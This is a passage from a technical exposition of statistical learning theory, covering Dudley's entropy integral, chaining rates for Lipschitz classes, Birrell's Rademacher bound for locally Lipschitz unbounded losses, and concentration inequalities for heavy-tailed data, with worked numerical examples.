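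Now link every point of Tᵢ to the nearest point of Tᵢ₋₁. Since the coarser cover has radius 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾D, no link at level i is longer than 2·2⁻ⁱD. From any point t of the finest set T_m, the links lead back through ever coarser covers to t₀. If t_m = t and each tᵢ₋₁ is the point to which tᵢ is linked, then

X_t − X_t₀ = (X_t₁ − X_t₀) + (X_t₂ − X_t₁) + … + (X_t_m − X_t_m₋₁).

The supremum over t is at most what we get by choosing the largest increment at each level separately, without requiring the chosen links to join up. Level i has N(2⁻ⁱD) links, one for each point of Tᵢ, and the increment along a link has σ at most 2·2⁻ⁱD/√n. The maximal inequality, applied at each level, gives

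E sup over T_m of X_t ≤ Σᵢ 2·2⁻ⁱD √(2 ln N(2⁻ⁱD) / n).

Every other point of T lies within 2⁻ᵐD of a point of T_m, so its value exceeds the supremum over T_m by at most 2⁻ᵐD. This excess tends to zero as m grows, so the bound holds for all of T when the sum includes infinitely many levels.

For the unit ball with k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, the levels contribute as follows.

| Level | Radius of the cover | Links, at most | Longest link | Contribution |
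|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 9.8 × 10⁶ | 1 | 0.00567 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1/2 | 0.00331 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.0 × 10¹² | 1/4 | 0.00188 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1/8 | 0.00105 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1/16 | 0.00057 |
| 6 and beyond | | | | 0.00066 |

Each level has several hundred times as many links as the previous one, but the links are half as long, and their number enters the bound only through the square root of its logarithm. The levels' contributions therefore shrink almost geometrically. They add up to 0.0131, or 4.16√(k/n), where the factor 4.16 does not depend on n or k.

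At this sample size chaining hardly improves on the single cover, which gave 0.0133. The difference appears only as n grows. For k = 10, the ratio of the single-cover bound to √(k/n) rises from 4.2 at a million data points to 5.7 at 10¹². Both bounds are well above the true value in the simplest case, a linear process whose increments have standard deviation exactly ‖s − t‖/√n. The supremum is then the length of a random vector, and its mean is at most √(k/n), which is 0.0032 at a million data points.

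### The entropy integral

The sum over levels is usually written as an integral. The number 2⁻ⁱD is twice the length of the interval from 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾D to 2⁻ⁱD, and on that interval N(ε) is at least N(2⁻ⁱD), because smaller balls cover less. So each level contributes at most 4√2/√n times the integral of √(ln N(ε)) over its own interval, and the intervals fit together without overlap:

E sup_t X_t ≤ (4√2/√n) ∫₀^(D/2) √(ln N(ε)) dε.

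This is Dudley's entropy integral. For the unit ball, the integrand is at most √k·√(ln(1 + 2/ε)). This grows without limit as ε goes to zero, but so slowly that the integral of √(ln(1 + 2/ε)) from 0 to 1/2 is 0.78, and the bound becomes 4.4√(k/n). Chaining removes the factor √(ln n) because it integrates the square root of the entropy over all scales, whereas the single cover uses its value at the finest scale.

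The chained bound still depends on the dimension k, which makes it loose for some classes. For linear predictors, Sutherland's single cover gives a bound that is too large by a factor of √(d ln n), and chaining over the parameters removes only the √(ln n). The √d remains because the distance ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ bounds |⟨θ₁ − θ₂, x⟩| for the worst case, an input that points exactly along θ₁ − θ₂. If the inputs have length 1 and point equally in all directions, the root-mean-square difference between the two predictions is only ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖/√d. Chaining with this smaller distance removes the √d as well.

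Richard Dudley introduced the integral in 1967 to study the continuity of Gaussian processes. In *The Sizes of Compact Subsets of Hilbert Space* (reprinted in 2010), Dudley proved that if the integral is finite, the process has a version with continuous sample functions. The bound on the expected supremum is due to Vladimir Sudakov, as Dudley said in *A Conversation with Dick Dudley* (Koltchinskii, Nickl and Rigollet, 2019). Dudley also recalled useful conversations with Volker Strassen about metric entropy. Chaining itself is older, and Andrei Kolmogorov pioneered it, according to the lecture notes *Mathematical Statistics*.

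Entropy integrals remain a standard tool for ERM. Van der Laan (2026) uses them in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* to reduce many convergence rate calculations to covering number bounds, which are already available for many function classes.

### Stopping the chain early

The integral can be infinite. If ln N(ε) = ε^(−a), the integrand is ε^(−a/2), and its integral down to zero diverges for every a ≥ 2. The bound is then useless, although the supremum may be small. We can avoid the divergence by stopping the chain at some scale η and bounding the remainder by its worst case, as in the argument with a single cover.

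Birrell proves a version of this for any process that is sub-Gaussian with respect to d, on a set of finite diameter Δ. For every η between 0 and Δ,

E sup_t X_t ≤ 2 E sup_(d(s,t) ≤ 2η) (X_t − X_s) + 8√2 ∫_(η/2)^(Δ/2) √(ln N(ε)) dε.

The constant is 8√2 instead of 4√2 because Birrell bounds the largest difference between any two values of the process, which takes one chain for each of the two points. The first part of the bound is the leftover, and the sub-Gaussian property alone does not control it. If the process is an average over n data points, as above, the worst case does. The difference X_t − X_s is then at most 2η, and the bound becomes

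E sup_t X_t ≤ 4η + (8√2/√n) ∫_(η/2)^(Δ/2) √(ln N(ε)) dε.

This holds for every η, so we can choose the best one. A larger η increases the worst-case term but removes levels from the chain. If the integral converges, we can let η go to zero and recover the bound without a cut-off. For functions with values in [−1, 1], Nagler gives the similar bound 4η + (12/√n) ∫_η^1 √(ln N(ε)) dε. The constant 12 is larger than 4√2 ≈ 5.7 mainly because Nagler's proof allows a link between any centre at one level and any centre at the next, whereas the argument above uses only one link per point.

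### Three regimes

The growth of the metric entropy at small scales determines how fast the bound falls with n. A bounded set of k parameters has entropy of order k ln(1/ε), which gives a rate of √(k/n). If a larger set has entropy ln N(ε) of order ε^(−a), the square root of the logarithm of the number of links at level i of the chain is about 2^(ia/2). Each of these links has length about 2⁻ⁱ, so the level contributes an amount proportional to 2^(−i(1 − a/2)).

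If a is below 2, the contributions shrink geometrically at finer levels, so the coarse levels dominate. The integral converges, and the rate is n^(−1/2), the same as for a single function, but the constant grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a/2) as a approaches 2.

If a > 2, the contributions grow from level to level and the finest one dominates, so the chain has to stop at some scale η > 0. Up to constants, the bound is then η + n^(−1/2) η^(1 − a/2). The two terms are equal when η^(a/2) = n^(−1/2), which gives η = n^(−1/a) and a rate of n^(−1/a).

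When a = 2, every level contributes the same amount. Stopping at η = n^(−1/2) takes about log₂(√n) levels, or about 10 for a million data points, so the rate is (ln n)/√n.

Lipschitz functions give an example of each power. Consider the class of functions from the cube [0, 1]ᵈ to [0, 1] that change between any two points by at most the distance between them, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. For d = 1, we can divide the interval into pieces of length ε and round the function's value at the start of each piece down to a multiple of ε. The function changes by at most ε from one piece to the next, so the rounded value rises one step, falls one step or stays the same. There are therefore at most about (1/ε)·3^(1/ε) rounded functions, and every function in the class is within 2ε of one of them. The entropy is thus of order 1/ε. In d dimensions there are ε⁻ᵈ small cubes instead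 of 1/ε pieces, so the entropy is of order ε⁻ᵈ and a = d.

| Class | Metric entropy | Rate from one cover | Rate from chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| k bounded parameters | k ln(1/ε) | √(k ln n / n) | √(k/n) |
| Lipschitz, d = 1 | ε⁻¹ | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| Lipschitz, d = 2 | ε⁻² | n^(−1/4) | (ln n) n^(−1/2) |
| Lipschitz, d = 3 | ε⁻³ | n^(−1/5) | n^(−1/3) |
| Lipschitz, d = 10 | ε⁻¹⁰ | n^(−1/12) | n^(−1/10) |

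For these large classes, chaining improves the bound by much more than a logarithmic factor. Chen and Jin (2020), in *Random Processes and Chaining*, use it to show that the largest gap over Lipschitz functions on [0, 1] is of order n^(−1/2). Reducing the bound by a factor of 10 therefore takes 100 times as much data with chaining, compared with 1,000 times as much with a single cover.

In 10 dimensions both methods give a poor rate. With a million data points, n^(−1/10) is 0.25, and halving this takes 1,024 times as many points. For d ≥ 3 no proof can give a better rate, because one function in the class already has a gap of order n^(−1/d) when the data are uniform on the cube. This function is the distance from x to the nearest training point. It is zero on the whole training sample, and its mean on new data is of order n^(−1/d) because n cubes need sides of about that length to fill the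 space. For d = 2 and uniform data, the true order is √(ln n / n), slightly below the bound, and a refinement called generic chaining removes the difference.

Smoother functions are easier to cover. For functions with s bounded derivatives, the entropy is of order ε^(−d/s), as Nagler notes. The ratio d/s is below 2 when s exceeds d/2, so in 10 dimensions six derivatives are enough for the rate n^(−1/2).

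The boundary at a = 2 is a property of the classes themselves, since the same threshold appears in the theory of Donsker classes. A class of functions is Donsker if √n times the difference between sample average and expectation, taken as a random function on the whole class, converges in distribution to a Gaussian process. This is a central limit theorem for all functions in the class at once. *Empirical and Gaussian processes on Besov classes* shows that, for a certain family of data distributions, a ball of functions with smoothness s, where s need not be a whole number, can be Donsker only if s ≥ d/2.

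Donsker theorems often use brackets in place of balls. A bracket is the set of all functions that lie between a given lower function and a given upper one. *Uniform Limit Theorems for Diffusion Means on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) quotes a theorem from Dudley's later book that a class is Donsker if the entropy integral for brackets is finite. Under the local Lipschitz condition, if θ is within ε of a centre θᵢ, its loss lies in the bracket between ℓ(θᵢ, z) − εL(z) and ℓ(θᵢ, z) + εL(z), which has root-mean-square width 2ε√(E L²). The losses over a bounded set of k parameters are therefore Donsker if E L² and the second moment of the loss at one parameter value are finite, even if the loss is unbounded.

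## The Rademacher bound for locally Lipschitz losses

Chaining requires a sub-Gaussian process, and for unbounded losses the generalisation gap is usually not one. In the running example, if θ has norm 1, then E exp(λR̂(θ)) is infinite for every λ ≥ n/2, whereas the sub-Gaussian condition requires it to be finite for all λ. So chaining the gap directly fails even with Gaussian inputs. Symmetrisation avoids this problem by replacing the gap with a randomly signed average, whose supremum we can bound while holding the data fixed. Birrell combines symmetrisation with the local Lipschitz condition to get a bound that requires only a finite second moment of L.

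### Only the signs are random

Fix the sample z₁, …, zₙ and let

X_θ = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ).

The expected supremum of X_θ over the signs is the empirical Rademacher complexity. For two parameters θ₁ and θ₂, write aᵢ = ℓ(θ₁, zᵢ) − ℓ(θ₂, zᵢ). With the sample fixed, these are just n numbers. A random sign times a number a satisfies

E exp(λσa) = cosh(λa) ≤ exp(λ²a²/2).

To see the inequality, compare the power series. The coefficient of (λa)²ʲ is 1/(2j)! on the left and 1/(2ʲ j!) on the right, and (2j)! is at least 2ʲ j!. Since the signs are independent, the bounds for the n points multiply:

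E_σ exp(λ(X_θ₁ − X_θ₂)) ≤ exp(λ² Σᵢ aᵢ² / (2n²)).

Hence X_θ is a sub-Gaussian process, and the distance between θ₁ and θ₂ is the root mean square of the aᵢ divided by √n. The argument works for any n finite numbers, so it makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. Outliers increase the distance only through the sum of squares. If one of a million loss differences has size 1,000 and the rest have size 1, the root mean square is 1.41 instead of 1.

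We bound the supremum for each sample separately and then average the bounds. If we averaged over the data before bounding the supremum, the infinite exponential moments would come back.

### From parameters to losses

Each θ determines a vector of n losses, (ℓ(θ, z₁), …, ℓ(θ, zₙ)). The local Lipschitz condition gives |aᵢ| ≤ L(zᵢ) d(θ₁, θ₂), so the root-mean-square distance between two loss vectors is at most Lₙ d(θ₁, θ₂), where

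Lₙ = √((1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ)²).

The map from parameters to loss vectors is Lipschitz with constant Lₙ. If N(ε) is the covering number of Θ, then N(ε/Lₙ) balls of radius ε cover the set of loss vectors. If Θ has diameter D, this set has diameter at most LₙD.

We can now apply Dudley's bound, stopped at a scale η, to the loss vectors:

Rad(ℓ∘Θ; S) ≤ 4η + (8√2/√n) ∫_(η/2)^(LₙD/2) √(ln N(ε/Lₙ)) dε.

The upper limit of the integral is LₙD rather than the true diameter, which may be smaller. The bound still holds because its right-hand side never decreases as the diameter grows. Birrell could not find a standard version of the entropy integral with this property and a free choice of η, so proved one first.

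Next, change the scale by setting ε = Lₙu and replacing η by Lₙη. Both terms then contain a factor Lₙ, which comes out in front:

Rad(ℓ∘Θ; S) ≤ Lₙ Cₙ(Θ),

Cₙ(Θ) = inf_(η>0) { 4η + (8√2/√n) ∫_(η/2)^(D/2) √(ln N(u)) du }.

The integral is zero by convention when η ≥ D. The factor Cₙ(Θ) depends only on the sample size and the geometry of the parameter set, so the data and the loss affect the bound only through Lₙ.

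It remains to average over samples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E Lₙ ≤ √(E Lₙ²), and E Lₙ² is simply E L². This proves Birrell's Theorem 26:

Radₙ(ℓ∘Θ) ≤ √(E L²) Cₙ(Θ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz step barely loosens the bound if Lₙ varies little between samples. In the running example, with a million data points, Lₙ is 21.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

### Parameters in a ball, and larger classes

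Suppose that Θ is the unit ball of some norm on k-dimensional space, and measure distances in the same norm. The diameter is 2 and the covering number is at most (1 + 2/ε)ᵏ, whichever norm we choose. The entropy integral converges, so we can let η go to zero:

Cₙ(Θ) ≤ 8√2 √(k/n) ∫₀¹ √(ln(1 + 2/u)) du.

Birrell uses ln(1 + 2/u) ≤ 2/u, which makes the integral at most 2√2. This gives

Radₙ(ℓ∘Θ) ≤ 32 √(E L²) √(k/n).

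For a ball of radius W the right-hand side has an extra factor W.

Choosing a different norm can reduce L. In the running example, replacing the Euclidean limit on the weights with a limit on the sum of their absolute values reduces L(x) from 2‖x‖² to twice the largest squared coordinate of x. For Gaussian inputs, L(x) then grows like ln d instead of d.

Θ does not even have to be finite-dimensional. Take the Lipschitz functions from the cube [0, 1]ᵈ to [0, 1] as predictors, and let θ be the function itself. The distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values. With squared loss and an unbounded label y, the factorisation from linear regression gives

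|ℓ(θ₁, z) − ℓ(θ₂, z)| ≤ |θ₁(x) − θ₂(x)| · 2(1 + |y|),

so L(z) = 2(1 + |y|). A finite variance of the labels is therefore enough for the theorem, and the rates from chaining carry over.

In this example, if y has the Pareto tail t⁻³, then y² has infinite variance, and the empirical risk of any one predictor typically differs from its population risk by an amount of order n^(−1/3). Yet for d = 1 the bound on the expected largest gap is of order n^(−1/2). The two rates are compatible because the average of y² over the sample adds the same error to the gap of every predictor. This error has mean zero, so it disappears from the expected largest gap, though it remains in the gap on a given sample. It does not affect the choice of predictor, since it does not change which one has the lowest empirical risk.

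### The excess risk of ERM

Symmetrisation doubles the complexity bound. For parameters in the unit ball,

E sup_θ [R(θ) − R̂(θ)] ≤ 64 √(E L²) √(k/n).

This step also needs the loss at some parameter value to have finite mean, possibly after subtracting an offset.

Birrell's Theorem 15 turns this into a bound on the excess risk. It allows for an imperfect optimiser, which returns some θ̂ with R̂(θ̂) ≤ inf_θ R̂(θ) + τ for a tolerance τ ≥ 0. Adding and subtracting the empirical risks gives

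R(θ̂) − inf_θ R(θ) ≤ sup_θ [R(θ) − R̂(θ)] + sup_θ [R̂(θ) − R(θ)] + τ.

The gap of θ̂ itself is at most the first supremum. The second supremum is needed because the lowest empirical risk may exceed the lowest population risk. Symmetrisation works equally well with the sign of the gap reversed, so each supremum has expectation at most 2 Radₙ(ℓ∘Θ), and the theorem follows:

E R(θ̂) − inf_θ R(θ) ≤ 4 √(E L²) Cₙ(Θ) + τ.

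On the unit ball this is at most 128 √(E L²) √(k/n) + τ. Besides the local Lipschitz condition and the finite mean, Theorem 15 requires the loss to be bounded below by a function of z with finite mean. Squared loss satisfies this because it is never negative. Theorem 15 also covers training that pairs each data point with several auxiliary random draws, and the formula above is for the case without them.

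The bound on the expectation also holds with a factor of 2 instead of 4. Comparing θ̂ with the best predictor θ⋆, as in the three-part decomposition of the excess risk, removes the need for the second supremum. If no minimiser exists, a fixed parameter whose risk is arbitrarily close to the infimum can replace θ⋆. Birrell's decomposition has the advantage of holding for every sample, and Birrell reuses it for a high-probability theorem.

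### The running example

In the running example E L² is 480, and its square root is 21.9. The bound on the expected largest gap is therefore

2 × 32 × 21.9 × √(10/1,000,000) ≈ 4.43.

No predictor in the class has a population risk above 1, and the empirical risk is never negative. So the largest gap cannot exceed 1 on any sample, and a bound of 4.43 is vacuous, meaning weaker than what we know without any data. Theorem 15 as stated gives twice as much, 8.87, for an excess risk that also cannot exceed 1. Subtracting the offset ‖θ‖² from the loss only lowers 4.43 to 4.07.

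The bound on the gap is below 1 only when n > 64² × 480 × 10 = 19,660,800. It decreases as 1/√n, so a bound below 0.1 requires 100 times as many points, about two billion.

In d dimensions the bound is 128 d √((d + 2)/n). A factor of √d comes from the number of parameters, and a factor of about d comes from L, since squared inputs grow with the dimension. The sample size needed for a non-vacuous bound therefore grows roughly like d³.

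| Dimension d | Root mean square of L | Bound at n = 1,000,000 | n at which the bound equals 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 49,152 |
| 10 | 21.9 | 4.43 | 19,660,800 |
| 100 | 202 | 129 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |

Much of the 4.43 comes from the constant 32. The inequality ln(1 + 2/u) ≤ 2/u is loose for small u, where most of the integral lies. The integral of √(ln(1 + 2/u)) from 0 to 1 is about 1.35, whereas Birrell's estimate is 2√2 ≈ 2.83. Evaluating the integral numerically reduces the constant from 32 to 15.3 and the bound to 2.12, which is still vacuous. Running a single chain from the centre of the ball, as in the derivation of Dudley's integral, lowers the constant to about 4.4 and the bound to 0.61. With this constant, about 370,000 data points are enough to bring the bound below 1.

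For the Euclidean norm, Maurer's vector contraction inequality gives the same formula with √2 in place of 32, which makes the bound 0.20. It is therefore the better choice for computing a numerical bound for a Euclidean ball. Chaining is more useful for other norms and for infinite-dimensional classes such as the Lipschitz functions, where the order of the bound in n matters more than the constant.

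Heavier tails have little effect on the bound in this example. Suppose the direction of x is still uniformly random, but its length is √6 P, where P has the Pareto tail t⁻⁵. The mean of ‖x‖² is still 10 and every predictor still has risk ‖θ‖², but ‖x‖ now has no exponential moment. The probability that ‖x‖² exceeds 100 is about 9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for Gaussian inputs. The root mean square of L rises from 21.9 to 26.8, and the bound rises from 4.43 to 5.43. The bound would be infinite for a tail of t⁻⁴ or heavier, because E L² would be infinite.

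### What earlier bounds assumed

The theorem came from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which produces artificial data, against a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish artificial data from real data. The training objective compares the discriminator's average output on the two kinds of data. To show that a finite sample is enough, one has to bound the difference between such averages and their expectations for all discriminators at once. This is the same problem as bounding the largest generalisation gap.

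Birrell (2024), in *Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals*, proved the complexity bound in order to bound the statistical error of GANs. That version has no cut-off η, so it is finite only if the entropy integral converges at zero. It was an alternative to a 2017 analysis by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, which assumes that the discriminators are Lipschitz in their parameters with a single constant. Birrell notes that, for the architectures people use, this assumption generally holds only if the data and the generator's input noise both have compact support.

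The discriminators in the main theorems of the GAN paper are bounded, but bounded functions can have an unbounded L. For example, tanh(⟨θ, x⟩) lies between −1 and 1, but its slope in θ can reach ‖x‖. McDiarmid's inequality applies directly to such discriminators, so the local Lipschitz condition is needed only to bound the complexity. In 10 dimensions, with standard Gaussian data, ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 and a million points, the complexity part of the classical theorem is 64 × √10 × √(10/1,000,000) = 0.64. The deviation term adds 0.003 at 99% confidence. The gap could be as large as 2, so this bound is not vacuous, even though the data are unbounded.

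Earlier work on GANs also allowed unbounded data, but under stronger conditions on the tails. By Birrell's account, Gérard Biau, Maxime Sangnier and Ugo Tanielian (2021) needed a sub-Gaussian assumption, while Jian Huang and colleagues (2022) needed a sub-exponential one and truncated the functions. Requiring only that L be square-integrable is much weaker, as the Pareto example shows, and removes the need to choose a ceiling. For the loss θz with θ in [−1, 1] and z from the Pareto distribution with tail t⁻³, E L² = 3, so the expected largest gap is at most 64√3/√n, compared with a rate of n^(−1/3) from truncation and Hoeffding's inequality. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Hoeffding bound holds with high probability, while the Rademacher bound is only an average over samples.

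High-probability bounds still often rely on tail assumptions. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh, 2025) uses generic chaining to derive guarantees for ERM in regression with sub-Weibull data. A sub-Weibull tail falls at least as fast as exp(−tᵃ), up to scale, for some a > 0. For a < 1 this is weaker than sub-exponential, but it still implies that all moments are finite and so rules out every Pareto distribution. However, the result covers dependent observations, which Birrell's proof does not, because symmetrisation swaps individual data points with independent copies.

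Even for bounded data, using the root mean square of L instead of its maximum can make the bound much smaller. Birrell's bound and the theorem that Bianchini and colleagues use for a loss in [0, B] both contain the factor √(k/n). Its coefficient is 64 times the root mean square of L in Birrell's bound and 44 times the maximum of L in the theorem. Birrell's bound is therefore larger when L is the same for all data points, but smaller once the root mean square falls below 69% of the maximum. For the falling point mass, where L is 200 on 1% of the data and zero elsewhere, the coefficient drops from 44 × 200 = 8,800 to 64 × 20 = 1,280.

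## High-probability bounds without a bounded loss

Let G be the largest gap sup_θ [R(θ) − R̂(θ)] on a given sample. Symmetrisation and chaining bound only its average over samples, E G. In the running example, Markov's inequality turns the bound of 4.43 on E G into a bound of 443 on G at δ = 0.01, because it multiplies by 1/δ. Even when the bound on E G is good, it falls only like 1/√n, so making δ ten times smaller takes 100 times as much data to keep the same bound on G. In the classical theorem, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the deviation term by only 22%, because δ enters through √(ln(1/δ)).

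The classical theorem gets its high-probability bound from McDiarmid's inequality, which requires a finite upper limit on h(z, z′), the bound on how much any predictor's loss changes when z′ replaces z. Most replacements instead restrict the distribution of h, and they differ in how heavy a tail they allow.

### Light tails

Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, treats h as a distance between data points. Let z and z′ be independent draws from the data distribution and σ a random sign. The sub-Gaussian diameter Δ is the smallest number such that, for every λ,

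E exp(λσ h(z, z′)) ≤ exp(λ²Δ²/2).

It never exceeds the ordinary diameter, the largest possible distance, and it can be finite when the ordinary diameter is infinite. For standard Gaussian data on the line with h = |z − z′|, for example, Δ = √2. If replacing zᵢ by z′ᵢ changes a function f of the sample by at most h(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)/n, then

P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2Δ²)).

The inequality can also help with bounded data. Kontorovich considers points that are almost always ±1 but take the values ±n with probability of order exp(−n²). Their average concentrates essentially like an average of Gaussians. McDiarmid's inequality uses the full range of 2n for every point, so its exponent is t²/(2n) and the bound gets worse as n grows.

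In the logistic regression example, with Gaussian inputs in 10 dimensions, the expected largest gap is at most 0.0063. The logistic loss changes by at most ‖yx − y′x′‖ when (x′, y′) replaces (x, y). This distance is at most ‖x‖ + ‖x′‖, and its sub-Gaussian diameter is at most √40, or about 6.3. At δ = 0.01, Kontorovich's inequality therefore adds 0.019 to the expectation, which gives a bound of 0.026, whereas Markov's inequality multiplies the expectation by 100.

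Squared loss needs more. In the running example h, the larger of ‖x‖² and ‖x′‖², has the tail of a squared Gaussian, so E exp(λh) is infinite for λ ≥ 1/2 and Δ is infinite too. Maurer and Pontil cover such sub-exponential tails. They fix all data points except one and measure the remaining fluctuation of f by the norm sup_(p≥1) (E|X|ᵖ)^(1/p)/p, which is finite for sub-exponential variables. If this norm is at most s/n for each data point, whatever the values of the others, then

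P(f − E f > t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (4e²s² + 2est)).

The exponent is quadratic in t when t is small, as for a Gaussian, and linear when t is large. In the running example, s is about 12.5, and G exceeds its mean by more than 0.15 with probability at most 1%. A companion inequality uses fourth moments in the leading term, which reduces the 0.15 to 0.045.

Birrell allows any distribution of h with a finite exponential moment. Suppose that E cosh(λh(z, z′)) ≤ exp(ξ(λ)) for 0 ≤ λ < K, where cosh(a) is the average of eᵃ and e⁻ᵃ. Then

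P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n sup_(0≤λ<K) {λt − ξ(λ)}).

If ξ(λ) = λ²Δ²/2 and K is infinite, this is Kontorovich's inequality. In the running example K = 1/2, but calculating the deviation at the 99% level only requires λ of about 0.0002. At that value, ξ(λ) is very nearly λ²E h²/2, with E h² = 174, and the deviation is 0.040.

Birrell's theorem is also more general than this formula because its bound on the effect of replacing zᵢ can also depend on the later data points zᵢ₊₁, …, zₙ, whereas Kontorovich's distance depends only on zᵢ and z′ᵢ. Birrell needs this for training methods that combine each data point with random noise, because the effect of changing the data point then depends on the noise.

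### How the exponential-moment proof works

Birrell's proof follows Kontorovich's and has four steps. Reveal the data points one at a time, and let Vᵢ be the change in the conditional mean of f when zᵢ becomes known:

Vᵢ = E[f | z₁, …, zᵢ] − E[f | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁].

These martingale differences Vᵢ sum to f − E f. Each Vᵢ is the change in f when a fresh draw z′ᵢ is replaced by zᵢ, averaged over z′ᵢ and the later data points.

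Next, Jensen's inequality moves this average outside the exponential:

E[exp(λVᵢ) | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁] ≤ E[exp(λ(f(…, zᵢ, …) − f(…, z′ᵢ, …))) | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁].

The variables zᵢ and z′ᵢ have the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the right-hand side unchanged but reverses the sign of the exponent. We can therefore replace the exponential by the average of the two versions, which is a hyperbolic cosine. Since cosh(a) increases with |a|, we can then replace the difference of the two values of f by its bound h(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)/n. The averaging has to come first because h bounds only the absolute value of the difference.

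The remaining term, E cosh(λh/n), is at most exp(ξ(λ/n)). This holds for every value of the earlier data points, so the n factors multiply, and E exp(λ(f − E f)) is at most exp(nξ(λ/n)). Chernoff's method then applies Markov's inequality to exp(λ(f − E f)) and picks the best λ. In this proof, h may depend on later data points because they are part of the average, but not on earlier ones, because the bound on each factor has to hold for all their values.

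The method loses a constant factor compared with McDiarmid's inequality. If h is a constant c, then cosh(λc) ≤ exp(λ²c²/2), whereas McDiarmid's proof has exp(λ²c²/8). The exponent in the final inequality is therefore four times smaller than McDiarmid's, and the deviation at a given confidence level is twice as large. Birrell traces this to Jensen's inequality. The variable Vᵢ lies in an interval of length c/n, but the difference between two independent copies can range from −c/n to c/n, an interval twice as long. Kontorovich calls the factor of 4 an artefact of the method. It matters little for unbounded losses, since McDiarmid's inequality gives no bound for them.

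### One large observation

When h has no exponential moment, every proof of this type fails at the first step, because E exp(λ(f − E f)) can be infinite for every λ > 0. No other proof can give a two-sided exponential bound in general, because averages of Pareto variables do not satisfy one.

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent with the Pareto tail P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. A single observation above nt raises the average by about t or more. At least one of the n observations is that large with probability about n(nt)⁻³, which decreases like a power of t. With a million observations, one of them exceeds 100,000 with probability about 10⁻⁹, and the average is then at least about 0.1 too high. If the average were exactly Gaussian with the same variance, an error that large would have probability about 10⁻²⁸⁹⁸.

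The Gaussian approximation is good for moderate deviations, where many observations each contribute a little. In this example, deviations beyond about four standard deviations are more likely to come from a single large observation. Heavy tails of this kind therefore have little effect on the bound at δ = 0.01 but determine it at δ = 10⁻⁹.

The best two-sided inequality one can hope for thus has a Gaussian part and a polynomial part. For sums this is a classical result of Sergei Nagaev. Li and Liu (2024), in *Concentration and Moment Inequalities for General Functions of Independent Random Variables*, extend it to general functions by working with moments instead of exponentials. If replacing zᵢ by z′ᵢ changes f by at most h(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)/n, they show that, for every p ≥ 1,

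E|f − E f|ᵖ ≤ E|(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)|ᵖ,

where the σᵢ are random signs. The proof replaces one data point at a time and uses Jensen's inequality and a swap, as above, but with |a|ᵖ in the role of exp(λa). The right-hand side involves only a sum of independent variables, for which many moment bounds are available. Markov's inequality then turns the moment bound into a tail bound. At p = 2 this is Chebyshev's inequality with variance at most E h²/n. In the running example all moments are finite, and the tenth moment gives a deviation of 0.041 at δ = 0.01, nearly as good as Birrell's 0.040.

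Sub-Weibull distributions have tails between exponential and polynomial. *Algorithmic Stability Unleashed* (Li et al., 2024) extends the sub-Gaussian diameter to these distributions. Li and Liu also cover them, but with an extra factor of ln(n + 1) in the large-deviation part of their bound.

Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, prove an inequality with both parts, assuming only that h has a finite p-th moment for some p ≥ 2. Up to constants that depend on p, with probability at least 1 − δ,

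|f − E f| ≲ √(E h² ln(4/δ) / n) + δ^(−1/p) n^(1/p−1) (E hᵖ)^(1/p).

The polynomial part grows as a smaller power of 1/δ than the bound from Markov's inequality. For p = 4, making δ ten times smaller multiplies the polynomial part by 1.8, compared with 10 for Markov's inequality. If p > 2, this part also falls faster than 1/√n, so for a fixed δ the Gaussian part dominates once n is large enough. In simulations, Lei and colleagues find the predicted transition between the two regimes.

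Li and Liu describe their approach as suitable even for infinite variance, but their inequalities for polynomial tails assume p ≥ 2, which makes the variance finite. Lei and colleagues cover 1 < p < 2. Their bound is the sum of the probabilities that each h(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)/n exceeds a fixed fraction of t, plus a term that can decay like any chosen power of t. Their example is a single variable that has Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. All its moments of order below 2 are finite, but its tail is of order t⁻², so a moment condition on h alone cannot imply an exponential bound.

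### Empirical risk rarely falls far below population risk

The generalisation gap is R − R̂, so an unusually large loss in the sample raises the empirical risk R̂ and makes the gap smaller. The gap is large when R̂ is too low. If the loss is never negative, a single data point cannot cause this, because even a loss of zero lowers R̂ by only R/n relative to its expectation. Many data points would need unusually small losses at once, and the probability of that is exponentially small even for heavy-tailed losses.

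Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, uses this asymmetry. For a single predictor, let m = E ℓ(θ, z)ᵖ for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2. Then for every t > 0

P(R(θ) − R̂(θ) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−((p − 1)/p) · n t^(p/(p−1)) / m^(1/(p−1))).

For p = 2 this bound is exp(−nt²/(2m)), a Gaussian tail that requires only a finite second moment. For the Pareto losses above, m = 3, and the probability that the average of a million losses lies 0.1 or more below its mean is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷²⁴. The probability that it lies 0.1 or more above its mean was 10⁻⁹.

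The proof rests on an inequality between numbers. For u ≥ 0 and 1 < p ≤ 2,

e⁻ᵘ ≤ 1 − u + uᵖ/p.

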